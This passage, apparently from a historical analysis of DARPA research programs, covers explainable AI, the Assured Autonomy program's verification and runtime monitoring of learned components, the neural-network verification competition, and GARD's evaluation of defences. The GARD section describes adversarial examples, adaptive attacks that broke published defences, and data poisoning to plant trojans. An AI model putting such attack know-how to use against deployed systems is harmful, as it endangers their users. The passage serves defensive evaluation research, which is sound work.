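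A comparison between countries would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done it properly. Shrinivasa and colleagues rank the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany as the leading contributors, while one of the studies they cite puts the United States and China first. The United States produces a great deal of AI research on every topic, so its lead is not evidence of DARPA's influence. A better test would be whether explainable AI grew faster as a share of American AI research than as a share of European AI research. Even then, the GDPR would make the result harder to interpret, because it also covers organisations outside Europe that use European data, as Chou and colleagues point out.

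Counting the papers that acknowledge funding from the XAI program would measure DARPA's direct contribution better than any of this evidence, and would replace the guess of 480. Researchers normally name their funders at the end of a paper, and some databases record the names. The count would still exclude papers by people who entered the field because DARPA had made it respectable, including those who received a "second wave" of money from other agencies.

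The effect on the field's name would be easier to test. Many researchers were already publishing on interpretability before August 2016, and their later papers would show when each began to write "explainable" or "XAI". If those with no American funding or dealings with European law switched soon after the solicitation, DARPA's title would be the most likely reason. If most of them switched only after May 2018, the regulation would be a stronger candidate.

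## How the Assured Autonomy program defined safety for machines that learn

The XAI program tried to help people judge when to rely on a machine. A driverless vehicle or an unmanned aircraft often has to act before anyone can make that judgement, so its designers need evidence in advance that it will behave safely. In August 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program to produce such evidence. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, focused on vehicles that rely partly on learned software.

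### Why the usual safety evidence was not enough

In DARPA's announcement (2017), Neema said that existing safety standards mainly suit systems with a human operator and assume that a system stops changing once it is in use. Developers of aviation software, for example, write down what a program must do, then test it until the tests have run every part of the code. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) that code no requirement accounts for may behave unexpectedly.

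This method fails for neural networks. Their behaviour depends on numbers set by training, so engineers can't trace a line of code to a requirement. Panellists at a Computing Research Association workshop (CRA, 2020) pointed out that a single test case can satisfy the usual rules for code coverage, because a network does much the same calculations on every input. Testing one photograph of a taxiway would run all the code but reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other photographs.

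Developers also struggle to specify what a network should do. An engineer can specify how hard a brake should grip when a driver presses the pedal, but nobody can list the combinations of pixels that show the centreline of a taxiway, so developers supply examples instead. Neema's slides for a panel, published in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), include the line "Data is the specification!" A specification made of examples does not cover conditions missing from them.

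Physical trials could in principle replace all this, but they take too long. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for applicants, cites a RAND Corporation report that establishing a driverless car's safety on the road would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare disasters.

### Continual assurance

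DARPA called its alternative continual assurance. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), defines this as designers' provisional assurance that a system is safe and functions correctly, which is then monitored, updated and evaluated as the system and its surroundings change.

The program's other central term was the learning-enabled component, which SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* defines as a component whose behaviour depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through learning. DARPA kept the definition broad so that the same tools would work for image classifiers, learned control policies and learned models of how a vehicle moves. The network that steered an aircraft by camera in the program's taxiing demonstrations did not strictly fit the definition, because it had finished its training beforehand. The difficulty in those demonstrations came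 from changes in the light, the weather and the runway.

The method produces an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a top claim with smaller claims and, eventually, with evidence. Some of the evidence is conditional, meaning that it counts only while stated conditions hold. For the taxiing aircraft, the steps are:

1. **Model the system.** Engineers describe how the camera, network, steering controller and aircraft affect one another. They state the top claim, for example that the nose wheel stays within 2 metres of the centreline.
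2. **Verify or test the network.** They look for situations in which its estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong enough to break the claim.
3. **Record the conditional evidence.** An invented example is that the network's error stays below half a metre in daylight, with visible markings and no runway crossing ahead.
4. **Monitor the conditions.** While the aircraft moves, separate software checks whether the images and the aircraft's position still fit the evidence.
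5. **Fall back on a safe action.** If they do not, the aircraft slows down or stops.

Neema divided the program into four technical areas. Three covered design and verification, monitoring and control, and "dynamic assurance", meaning assurance cases that software could evaluate during operation. In the fourth, companies supplied vehicles and test problems. Like the evaluators in GARD, these companies could not also win contracts for the methods under test.

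The briefing also set out numerical targets over three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that designers can verify | Over 10 dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 complex ones |
| Extra computing load from monitors | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
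| Items of conditional evidence | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The dimensions are the quantities that describe the system's state, such as position and speed. Neema presented the figures as illustrations and asked each team to propose its own measures. The program therefore had goals for scale but no single score for ranking its teams, such as DARPA had used to rank speech recognisers.

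### Proving things about a network

Formal verification means using mathematics to prove that a system has a property for every case in a defined set. A tool for neural networks takes in the network, a set of possible inputs and a required property of the output. It returns a proof, an input that breaks the requirement, or no answer in the time available. For a network f that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, a typical requirement is

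for every image x that differs from photograph p by at most ε in each pixel: |f(x) − f(p)| ≤ δ

If ε is 1% of full brightness and δ is 0.2 metres, a proof would guarantee that noise within ε in this photograph never moves the estimate by more than 0.2 metres.

Such proofs become hard as networks grow. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two possible states, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. A version of Boeing's taxiing network had more than two million adjustable numbers and took in 216,000 values per image. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) write in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering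 Lifecycle* that formal methods are hard to scale because the number of possible states explodes. In 2020 Cofer wrote that his team could not "yet" rely on formal methods for learned components.

A proof also covers only the inputs in the chosen set, and a faster tool would not change that. If the set contains only slightly noisy versions of a photograph taken at noon, the proof does not cover a photograph taken at four o'clock, when the aircraft casts a long shadow.

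One way to verify a system that contains a neural network is to reason about everything except the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this to TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. It models the controller and the aircraft as moving in discrete steps, and finds assumptions about the network's outputs under which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. This replaces an unmanageable question about images with a smaller one about estimates of distance and angle. The method doesn't establish that the network satisfies these assumptions, so that has to be shown separately.

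### Testing the taxiing network

Simulation produced the most revealing results about TaxiNet. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) used VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit, to test the network. VerifAI takes a description of possible conditions and a safety requirement, runs simulations and returns the cases that fail. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network but did not tell them which images it was trained on, so they did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

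The runs varied in time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. In each run, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it, then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. TaxiNet managed this in 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

The failures had recognisable causes. TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning and veered off at runway intersections. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture, but this stopped when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. They also replaced the network's position estimates with the aircraft's true position. The aircraft then passed the tests it had failed, which showed that the steering controller had not caused the failures.

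Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82%. Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86%, with 0.5% of runs leaving the runway, but performance elsewhere on the runway got worse. In another experiment, adding images of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate to 73%. Fremont and colleagues wrote that the remaining 14% failure rate was clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing had never meant to deploy this prototype.

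### Recognising unfamiliar images

If developers cannot remove every fault, the vehicle needs to notice when it has left the conditions they tested. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a method from Vanderbilt University based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for comparing a new case with a set of known ones. The detector takes in an image and returns a measure of how unusual it is. One way to do this is to train a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, which it will do badly for an unfamiliar one. The rebuilding error becomes the image's strangeness score, and the detector compares it with the scores of images set aside earlier:

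p = (number of set-aside images at least as strange + 1) / (number of set-aside images + 1)

Suppose that 4 of 999 set-aside images are at least as strange as the new one. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and the detector might raise an alarm. The alarm threshold is a compromise between missing strange images and raising false alarms. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the alarm sounds whenever p is 0.005 or lower, ordinary images will set it off about once every 20 seconds. An image can also look ordinary and still cause the network to make a mistake, so the detector needs support from other monitors.

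### Turning a warning into a decision

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes software that combines the camera image, the network's estimates and a warning about unfamiliar images into the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The software calculates this probability for now and for about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the chance of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim that the aircraft is within it no longer holds. The software also uses a simple model of the danger to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop. The researchers and their industrial partners chose the 30% threshold by judgement, because a lower one would have stopped the aircraft too often.

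In simulation, this helped most when the taxiing network faced conditions it had not been trained on. One network had learned only from clear-weather images. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, its own estimates revealed 1% of the moments when the aircraft was outside the limit, while the probability model detected 99%. But the model also gave false alarms at 20% of the moments when the aircraft was within the limit. Asaadi and colleagues were "cautiously optimistic" and acknowledged that their validation was not exhaustive. Their model also learned from data, including about 37,000 images, so it needs assurance too.

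Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace preferred monitors that engineers could check by traditional means. One tracked the aircraft by GPS, another found the centreline with conventional image processing, and a third used motion sensors when neither was available. A selector chose the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager made the aircraft proceed normally, slow down or halt. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. In a demonstration at four in the afternoon, it deliberately used a network trained only on morning images. The network steered badly, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

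The proofs therefore covered the simple software around the network, which engineers could analyse, and the network itself could still be faulty. This suits taxiing because GPS and other sources can also measure an aircraft's position, but GPS would not help if the network had to recognise a person on the runway. Cofer himself raised the general problem when he asked whether monitors and backups can be simpler than the component they guard.

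### Assurance cases that change in operation

*I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that traditional assurance cases suit the period before deployment but can become wrong or out of date afterward unless people reassess them by hand. A dynamic case uses monitors while the system runs. Asaadi and colleagues thought the written argument should change only between missions, because its purpose is to convince people, while the probability attached to a claim could change from moment to moment, because software acts on it. In practice, the aircraft updated its confidence in a claim without changing the argument.

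Most of these ideas were older than the program. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai had proposed dynamic safety cases with Ibrahim Habli in 2015. Cofer based his design on a 2017 industry standard for limiting the behaviour of complex flight software, and cited a 2013 report for the Air Force that Xenofon Koutsoukos had co-written. As with explainable AI, DARPA began with people who were already working on the problem. It paid them to connect their methods and try them on the same vehicles.

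### The demonstrations

The first phase had ended by January 2020, when DARPA described three demonstrations in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020):

| Partner and vehicle | Research teams | Task | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing: simulator and small test aircraft | UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | Follow the centreline and avoid obstacles | Went around an obstacle and stopped when the camera's view was obscured |
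| US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center: Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles | "Significant" improvement over a baseline system |
| Northrop Grumman: undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University, University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map | Much less time and energy needed |

The Army demonstration came closest to the full method. HRL's researchers calculated which circumstances could lead to a bad outcome and confirmed in simulation that those circumstances did. They proved safety properties of a mathematical model of the learned components and checked the proofs by computer. A monitor then measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model. A verified component on the vehicle sorted laser-measured points into ground and everything else, so the vehicle could find obstacles in its path.

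DARPA published no figures for the ground and undersea results. The undersea result was mainly a gain in efficiency, since the vehicle combined work that would normally take several missions, and faster inspection is not necessarily safer. The best numbers come from the taxiing research, where the teams measured their methods' performance in a simulator.

Neema said that important work remained before anyone could use the technologies in the real world. In the second phase, researchers would have to make them more mature and scalable, cover more hazards, handle changes in the environment better and improve how vehicles respond when something goes wrong. Collins's plans for that phase included keeping an aircraft a safe distance from others in flight, where it can't simply stop.

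### A proven component in an open world

Critics of formal verification can fairly object that verifying a component proves little about how a machine will behave in an open environment. Asaadi and colleagues accepted part of this, noting that an aircraft can stray from the centreline even when its network estimates the position accurately. Designers also cannot list every condition a vehicle will meet. The program therefore stated the conditions under which its evidence held and relied on monitors and fallbacks outside them. With this approach, designers do not have to predict what will go wrong, provided the vehicle can detect a problem when it occurs.

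That is a good answer for an aircraft on a taxiway with a working GPS receiver, but a weaker one where nobody knows what to monitor or where no action is safe. Slides by Boeing (2024) on managing failures in flight describe software that matches each foreseen event to a prepared action, followed by the question "How do we deal with unknown unknowns?"

Outside assessments of the program were favourable but limited. Ellis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Army's research laboratory, credited it with advancing both formal methods and run-time monitoring. They also found that nobody had a framework for comparing how thorough or effective the many new assurance techniques were. In *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the program's staff pointed to a verification competition and an established community of researchers as well as the tools.

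DARPA assessed the program in its solicitation for a successor, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (June 2022). It said that the new tools found faults in learned components faster, and that monitoring and recovery kept systems safe in operation. But it also said that the only way to repair a fault was to retrain the component, which might not work, and that vehicles used their fallbacks so often that they could fail to complete their missions. DARPA had a reason to stress these shortcomings because it was justifying new spending, but both fit the taxiing results, in which one run in seven still failed after retraining and a monitor raised false alarms at a fifth of the safe moments.

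To remedy this, DARPA proposed changing the learned components themselves by combining neural networks with explicit rules and reasoning. Other researchers kept working on the original plan. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that methods for updating safety arguments during operation still generally lack a strong connection to design-time verification results, and proposes a framework to join the two.

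## How the label "assured autonomy" spread in universities

In *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the staff of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program claimed that, besides producing new tools, it had established a "community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety". They pointed to workshops, a competition in verifying neural networks and a shared online platform. Universities meanwhile began to use the program's name for institutes, workshops and a conference, but their use of the name had rather little to do with that community.

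### The verification competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, is the best evidence for the claim. University researchers organise it, and it has taken place every year since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges a contract from the Assured Autonomy program, along with support from the Air Force, the Navy and the National Science Foundation. One co-author, Taylor Johnson, works at Vanderbilt University, which had a team in the program. Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, was also a professor at Vanderbilt, according to the speaker list for a 2021 panel at ARLIS. A laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the cloud computing that teams used to test their entries in 2022. DARPA therefore supported some of the organisers' research, but it was one funder among several.

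A tool solves a problem if, within a set time, it either proves that a neural network meets a requirement or finds a counterexample, an input for which the network doesn't. Each requirement has a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. Since 2021 the organisers have used two standard file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the requirement, so that every tool can attempt the same problems.

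One standard problem uses ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. If another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it, the network must not rate a strong left or right turn as the worst option.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the scores as 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for no answer and minus 150 for a wrong one. A tool that guesses, and is right with probability p, earns an average of

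10p − 150(1 − p)

points per problem, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. Teams therefore do better to leave a problem unanswered unless they are nearly certain.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, whereas evaluators of speech recognisers had a correct transcript. In 2021 they settled disagreements by majority vote. Since 2022 a tool that reports a violation has had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to catch, because the tool loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Brix and colleagues warned that few or none of the tools fully allowed for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which can invalidate a proof.

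Rounding also caused trouble with counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy its condition exactly. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a rival that proved the requirement holds.

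The problems grew quickly in the first three years, as figures from Brix and colleagues show:

| Year | Teams | Sets of problems | Adjustable numbers in the largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 855,600 |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | 42 million |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 138 million |

The largest network in 2022 was about 160 times the size of the largest in 2020, and far larger than Boeing's taxiing network. But size is a poor measure of difficulty. Brix and colleagues noted that some fairly small networks were still intractable, and that large ones remained a challenge when a requirement let many inputs vary at once. They also found year-to-year progress hard to measure because both the problems and the tools kept changing. Nobody has run old verification tools on new tests, as the Cornell group did with its text retrieval systems.

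Participation has grown much less. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues counted 11 teams in 2026. The community is small, but it draws participants from well beyond DARPA's contractors. The 2026 tools came from the United States, Germany, France, Britain, Australia and India, and one came from a researcher with no affiliation.

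The teams have also converged on similar methods, as speech researchers did. In 2020 they all used ordinary processors. By 2022 the three best teams used graphics processors and a technique called branch and bound. In this technique, a tool first calculates limits on the network's outputs across all permitted inputs. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in 2021, 2022 and 2026.

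DARPA did not start this line of research. Clark Barrett of Stanford and his colleagues published Reluplex, an early verification tool, in 2017, the year DARPA announced the program. Stanford then joined the program's Collins Aerospace team, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, where the program presents its results. At a conference in May 2018, Barrett spoke on verifying deep networks a few hours after Neema's keynote on Assured Autonomy (SoS-VO's *2018 Program Agenda* (2018)). The program brought together researchers who were already working on a common problem, and paid some of them.

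### The workshops and the platform

Of the workshops, the competition's host has the clearest later history. In 2021 it was the fourth Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). By 2024 the host was the seventh International Symposium on AI Verification, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). The numbering suggests that these were the same annual meeting, held since about 2018 and later renamed. It met again in Lisbon in July 2026. The new title omits "autonomous", and neither title includes "assured autonomy".

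The platform, CPS-VO, is a website for research on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. The program released its tools there and also planned to release them through the Pentagon's AI centre. CPS-VO also hosts other groups' work, including a report on assured autonomy that DARPA did not commission. The program's own Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has been less active, and the latest event announced there is a conference in October 2024. The annual competition is much stronger evidence of a community, because a website can stay online for years without one.

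### Who took up the name

Four initiatives outside the program used its name or something very close to it:

| Initiative | Dates | Source of money | Link to DARPA's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuring Autonomy International Programme, York | 2018–2023 | Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York | None stated |
| Assured Autonomy workshops and report | 2019–2020 | Computing Community Consortium | A researcher from the program sat on a panel |
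| Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy | From 2020 | Johns Hopkins University | Neema and an institute director appeared at the same event |
| International Conference on Assured Autonomy | 2022–2024 | Support from Johns Hopkins | The program's portal advertised it, and Vanderbilt hosted it in 2024 |

The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists agree on research priorities, held three workshops on assured autonomy between October 2019 and July 2020. More than a hundred people took part in the year-long effort, according to the consortium's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020). Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin, who led the effort, wrote in his slides on the report that two working groups coordinating research across federal agencies had requested the workshops. Government officials beyond DARPA's program staff therefore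 helped to spread the label.

Participants used the label in different ways. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2020) records that the safety panel, which included Darren Cofer of the Collins team, was mainly concerned that existing certification methods do not suit autonomous systems. The panel mentioned DARPA's program only as an example of defence work on the problem. Howard Shrobe of MIT proposed that an assured system should be very likely to do what people expect and able to explain its decisions, which was also the aim of the XAI program. The human factors panel wanted systems that work well in teams with people. By the final report, assurance also covered privacy, fairness and ethics.

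Johns Hopkins used the label just as broadly. In *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) report that the university president's office invested $30 million in the institute. Some of its first ten projects closely resemble DARPA's research. One combined physical models, neural networks and formal proofs to verify unmanned systems, and another used monitors to keep city infrastructure safe. Others dealt with policy for driverless cars and attacks on privacy in health care. The institute was still active in March 2024, when it led the university's part in a new national consortium on AI safety, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helps run it.

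Little connects the institute to DARPA's staff. A listing for *The Future of Humans and Machines*, an event on assuring AI, names as speakers both Neema and Cara LaPointe, then co-director of the institute. This suggests that they knew each other's work, but not that his program led Johns Hopkins to found the institute.

The conference has a closer connection. Its first chair, Lanier Watkins, worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory and led one of the institute's projects. The laboratory supported the second meeting, in June 2023, and the third took place at Vanderbilt in October 2024. The conference is small, and the proceedings of the third meeting run to 124 pages, according to IEEE's *2024 International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA 2024)* (2025), enough for about 15 papers of eight pages each.

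### An older name

NASA was using the term "assured autonomy" more than two years before DARPA announced its program. In January 2015 Edgar Waggoner, a NASA director, told a congressional committee that "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation" was one of six main themes of the agency's aeronautics research (Waggoner (2015), in *Statement of Dr. Edgar G. Waggoner*). The work he described was mostly meant to let drones share the sky with piloted aircraft. It covered detecting other aircraft, radio links, designing ground control stations, and new methods for verifying and certifying autonomous systems. By August 2016 NASA had a roadmap for the theme, which Ballin (2016) presented in *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6*, and was planning a new project to carry it out. The theme still had the same title in NASA's *Strategic Implementation Plan* (2019).

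As with "explainable AI", DARPA adopted an existing phrase and narrowed its meaning, here to continual assurance for machines that learn. This time, however, the broader meaning prevailed. Johns Hopkins and the consortium used the term more as NASA did, without limiting it to learned components. They may have taken the phrase from either agency or put two ordinary words together themselves. Because "assured autonomy" is a plain description, unlike "XAI", its use is much weaker evidence of DARPA's influence.

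### York's separate start

The University of York is the best example of similar research starting without DARPA. The university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme on 9 November 2017, twelve weeks after DARPA's announcement. They could have borrowed the name in that time, but they could hardly have planned a £12 million initiative. University of York (2017) traced the programme to a 2016 review by the foundation, which found that assuring safety was among the biggest obstacles to using robots and autonomous systems. York had also been doing research and training in system safety for 30 years.

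Both funders were probably responding to the same developments, since the problem of testing autonomous systems was by then apparent outside DARPA too. DARPA (2017) likewise cited a 2016 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. DARPA's briefing for applicants quoted a Defense Department strategy of May 2015 that called existing test methods insufficient for autonomous systems. The briefing also referred to the investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving Tesla.

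York's work has lasted at least as well as the American initiatives. By 2023 it had produced 169 peer-reviewed papers, paid for 26 demonstration projects and trained over 1,000 people, according to University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. These figures are York's own and measure activity more than influence. But Lloyd's Register Foundation renewed its support, and its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists funding until 2028. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder with no part in the original grant, then paid for a doctoral training centre at York. The centre's title refers to "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems", which is very close to continual assurance.

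### Competing names

Researchers have used several other names for all or part of this work. A group that first met at the Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014 called it "verification of autonomous systems" (Robotistry's *Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group Meeting*), and a 2016 robotics workshop used the same name. York chose "safe autonomy" for a £35 million research facility it announced in 2019. LaPointe and colleagues treated "trustworthy" and "assured" autonomy as the same thing.

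"Run-time assurance" is a narrower term that covers only monitors and backups like those in the Collins taxiing demonstration. The consortium's safety panel recommended this technique for systems that nobody can fully verify beforehand. An engineer who builds such a monitor has little reason to call the work assured autonomy, because other engineers can tell from the narrower term what the device does. The same is true of "neural network verification". The broader label is more useful to a university that wants to bring engineers, lawyers and ethicists into one institute.

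### Applying the tests of a field

Assured autonomy meets the first criterion for a field because people the program never funded use the name, although NASA used it first. It has an institute and a conference, but the conference is small, and the latest meeting listed on the program's portal was in 2024. Newcomers can start with the consortium's report or York's guidance, although York's doctoral centre teaches the subject under another title.

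Work under the label most lacks shared problems and standards of evidence. A proof about a network, a study of teamwork and a policy for driverless cars have no common measure of success. Three years after DARPA set numerical targets for its own teams, Topcu's slides listed a way of characterising progress and gaps as still needed. Assured autonomy is therefore closer to what Rip and Voß call an umbrella term than to a research field.

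Neural network verification has a much better claim to being a research field than assured autonomy does. Its researchers have an annual meeting, standard file formats and an agreed definition of a solution, and the competition reports give newcomers an overview of the methods. They have also continued their work with other funding. DARPA deserves some credit because it supported several of the people involved while the competition was taking shape. But those researchers had working tools before the contracts began, and the Air Force, the Navy and the National Science Foundation also funded the research.

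## How the robustness-against-deception program tested defences

The Assured Autonomy teams mostly dealt with accidents, such as a shadow confusing a taxiing aircraft. DARPA started its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in 2019 to develop defences against attackers, who search for weaknesses in AI systems deliberately and can keep searching until they find one. By then, researchers had been publishing defences for years, and other researchers had broken most of them.

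### Years of broken defences

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. These are inputs deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gets them wrong. Bruce Draper took over GARD from Hava Siegelmann shortly before work began. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, he recalled a famous case in which researchers added a little noise to a picture of a panda and the network classified it as a gibbon.

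Defences followed quickly, but Croce and Hein (2020) write in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that stronger or better adapted attacks broke most of them. They cite studies from 2017 and 2018, including one in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Defences often looked strong because of how researchers tested them. Many attacks calculate which small pixel changes would hurt the network most, then make those changes. Some defences interfere with this calculation, so the attack fails even though the harmful changes still exist. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence to look for these changes in another way.

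Adversarial training was one of the few defences that nobody had defeated. The developer creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues published what became the standard version. DARPA called the approach promising in its GARD solicitation because it works against any attack that keeps its changes to the input within a set limit. It also noted that the training is slow and does not protect against other kinds of change.

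By February 2019, when DARPA issued the program's solicitation, researchers had a shared problem and a baseline defence, and they had learned to distrust any defence that nobody had tried hard to break. The field's main weakness was that it had no standard way to test defences.

### What DARPA asked for

GARD's theorists had to explain what makes models vulnerable and work out the limits of what a defence can achieve. The other research teams had to build the defences, which could cover attacks on training data, since these are one way to plant a trojan. The evaluation contractor would build the software for running the tests, and a government evaluator would design the tests.

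DARPA complained in the solicitation that existing evaluations often relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security". In the usual test, researchers change every pixel of a digital image by a tiny amount. A real attacker may not have access to the image file but could put a sticker on the object in front of the camera. DARPA's program announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA wanted at least one test with physical objects in every phase, and wanted teams to report how much computing and energy their defences used.

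However, researchers had a good reason to use tiny changes. If the changes are small enough, everyone can agree that the correct answer is still the same, which makes scoring simple. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, accept that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for security. DARPA planned to use Madry's defence, which is built around limited changes, as the baseline for its scores.

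### From a scenario to a score

A thorough evaluation of a defence has five steps, shown here for an invented system that reads road signs:

1. **Set the scenario.** The evaluator specifies the task and what the attacker may change. For example, the system must recognise the signs in 1,000 photographs, and the attacker may alter each pixel slightly.
2. **State what the attacker knows.** In a white-box test the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box test the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a blind test the attacker cannot even do that and knows little about the system.
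3. **Run standard attacks.** The evaluator uses published attacks with the same settings for every defence, so that the results are comparable.
4. **Design an adaptive attack.** Someone studies the defence, works out why the standard attacks failed and changes them accordingly.
5. **Report the worst result.** An image counts as correct only if the system classified it correctly under every attack.

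The result is the robust accuracy. In principle it is

robust accuracy = images classified correctly under every permitted change / all images tested

Evaluators cannot try every permitted change to an input, and calculating exact accuracy under attack is impractical for large networks. They instead use attacks to search for changes that cause errors. An attack may miss some of these changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

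Suppose the system correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 photographs without an attack, 700 under a standard attack and 150 under an adaptive one. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%. A developer who tested only standard attacks would report a robust accuracy of 70%, but the defensible figure is 15%, assuming the system also classified those 150 photographs correctly under the standard attack.

Real defences have lost just as much accuracy under stronger attacks. One defence was published in 2020 with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, reduced this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that one of the four had been unexpectedly effective, so they tried a very simple adaptive attack. They ran it with 30 random starts instead of one, which reduced the figure to 7.4%.

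### GARD's targets

DARPA wanted to know how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defence could restore, and how it compared with existing defences. The solicitation defined two scores, based on four measurements of accuracy:

share of loss restored = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the accuracy of an undefended system that nobody is attacking, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with the baseline defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA set these targets:

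| Type of input | Score | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Share of loss restored | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Images | Improvement over baseline | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound and video | Share of loss restored | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Sound and video | Improvement over baseline | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

Both scores depend heavily on the attack. Suppose that an undefended version of the road-sign system gets 95% right without an attack and 5% under attack, and that the baseline defence gets 45% under either kind of attack. Under the standard attack, the new defence gets 70% right, so it restores 65/90 of the loss, or 0.72, and scores 65/40, or 1.6, against the baseline. It meets both first-phase targets for images. Under the adaptive attack, the same defence gets only 15% right, so its scores fall to 0.11 and 0.25 and it misses both targets.

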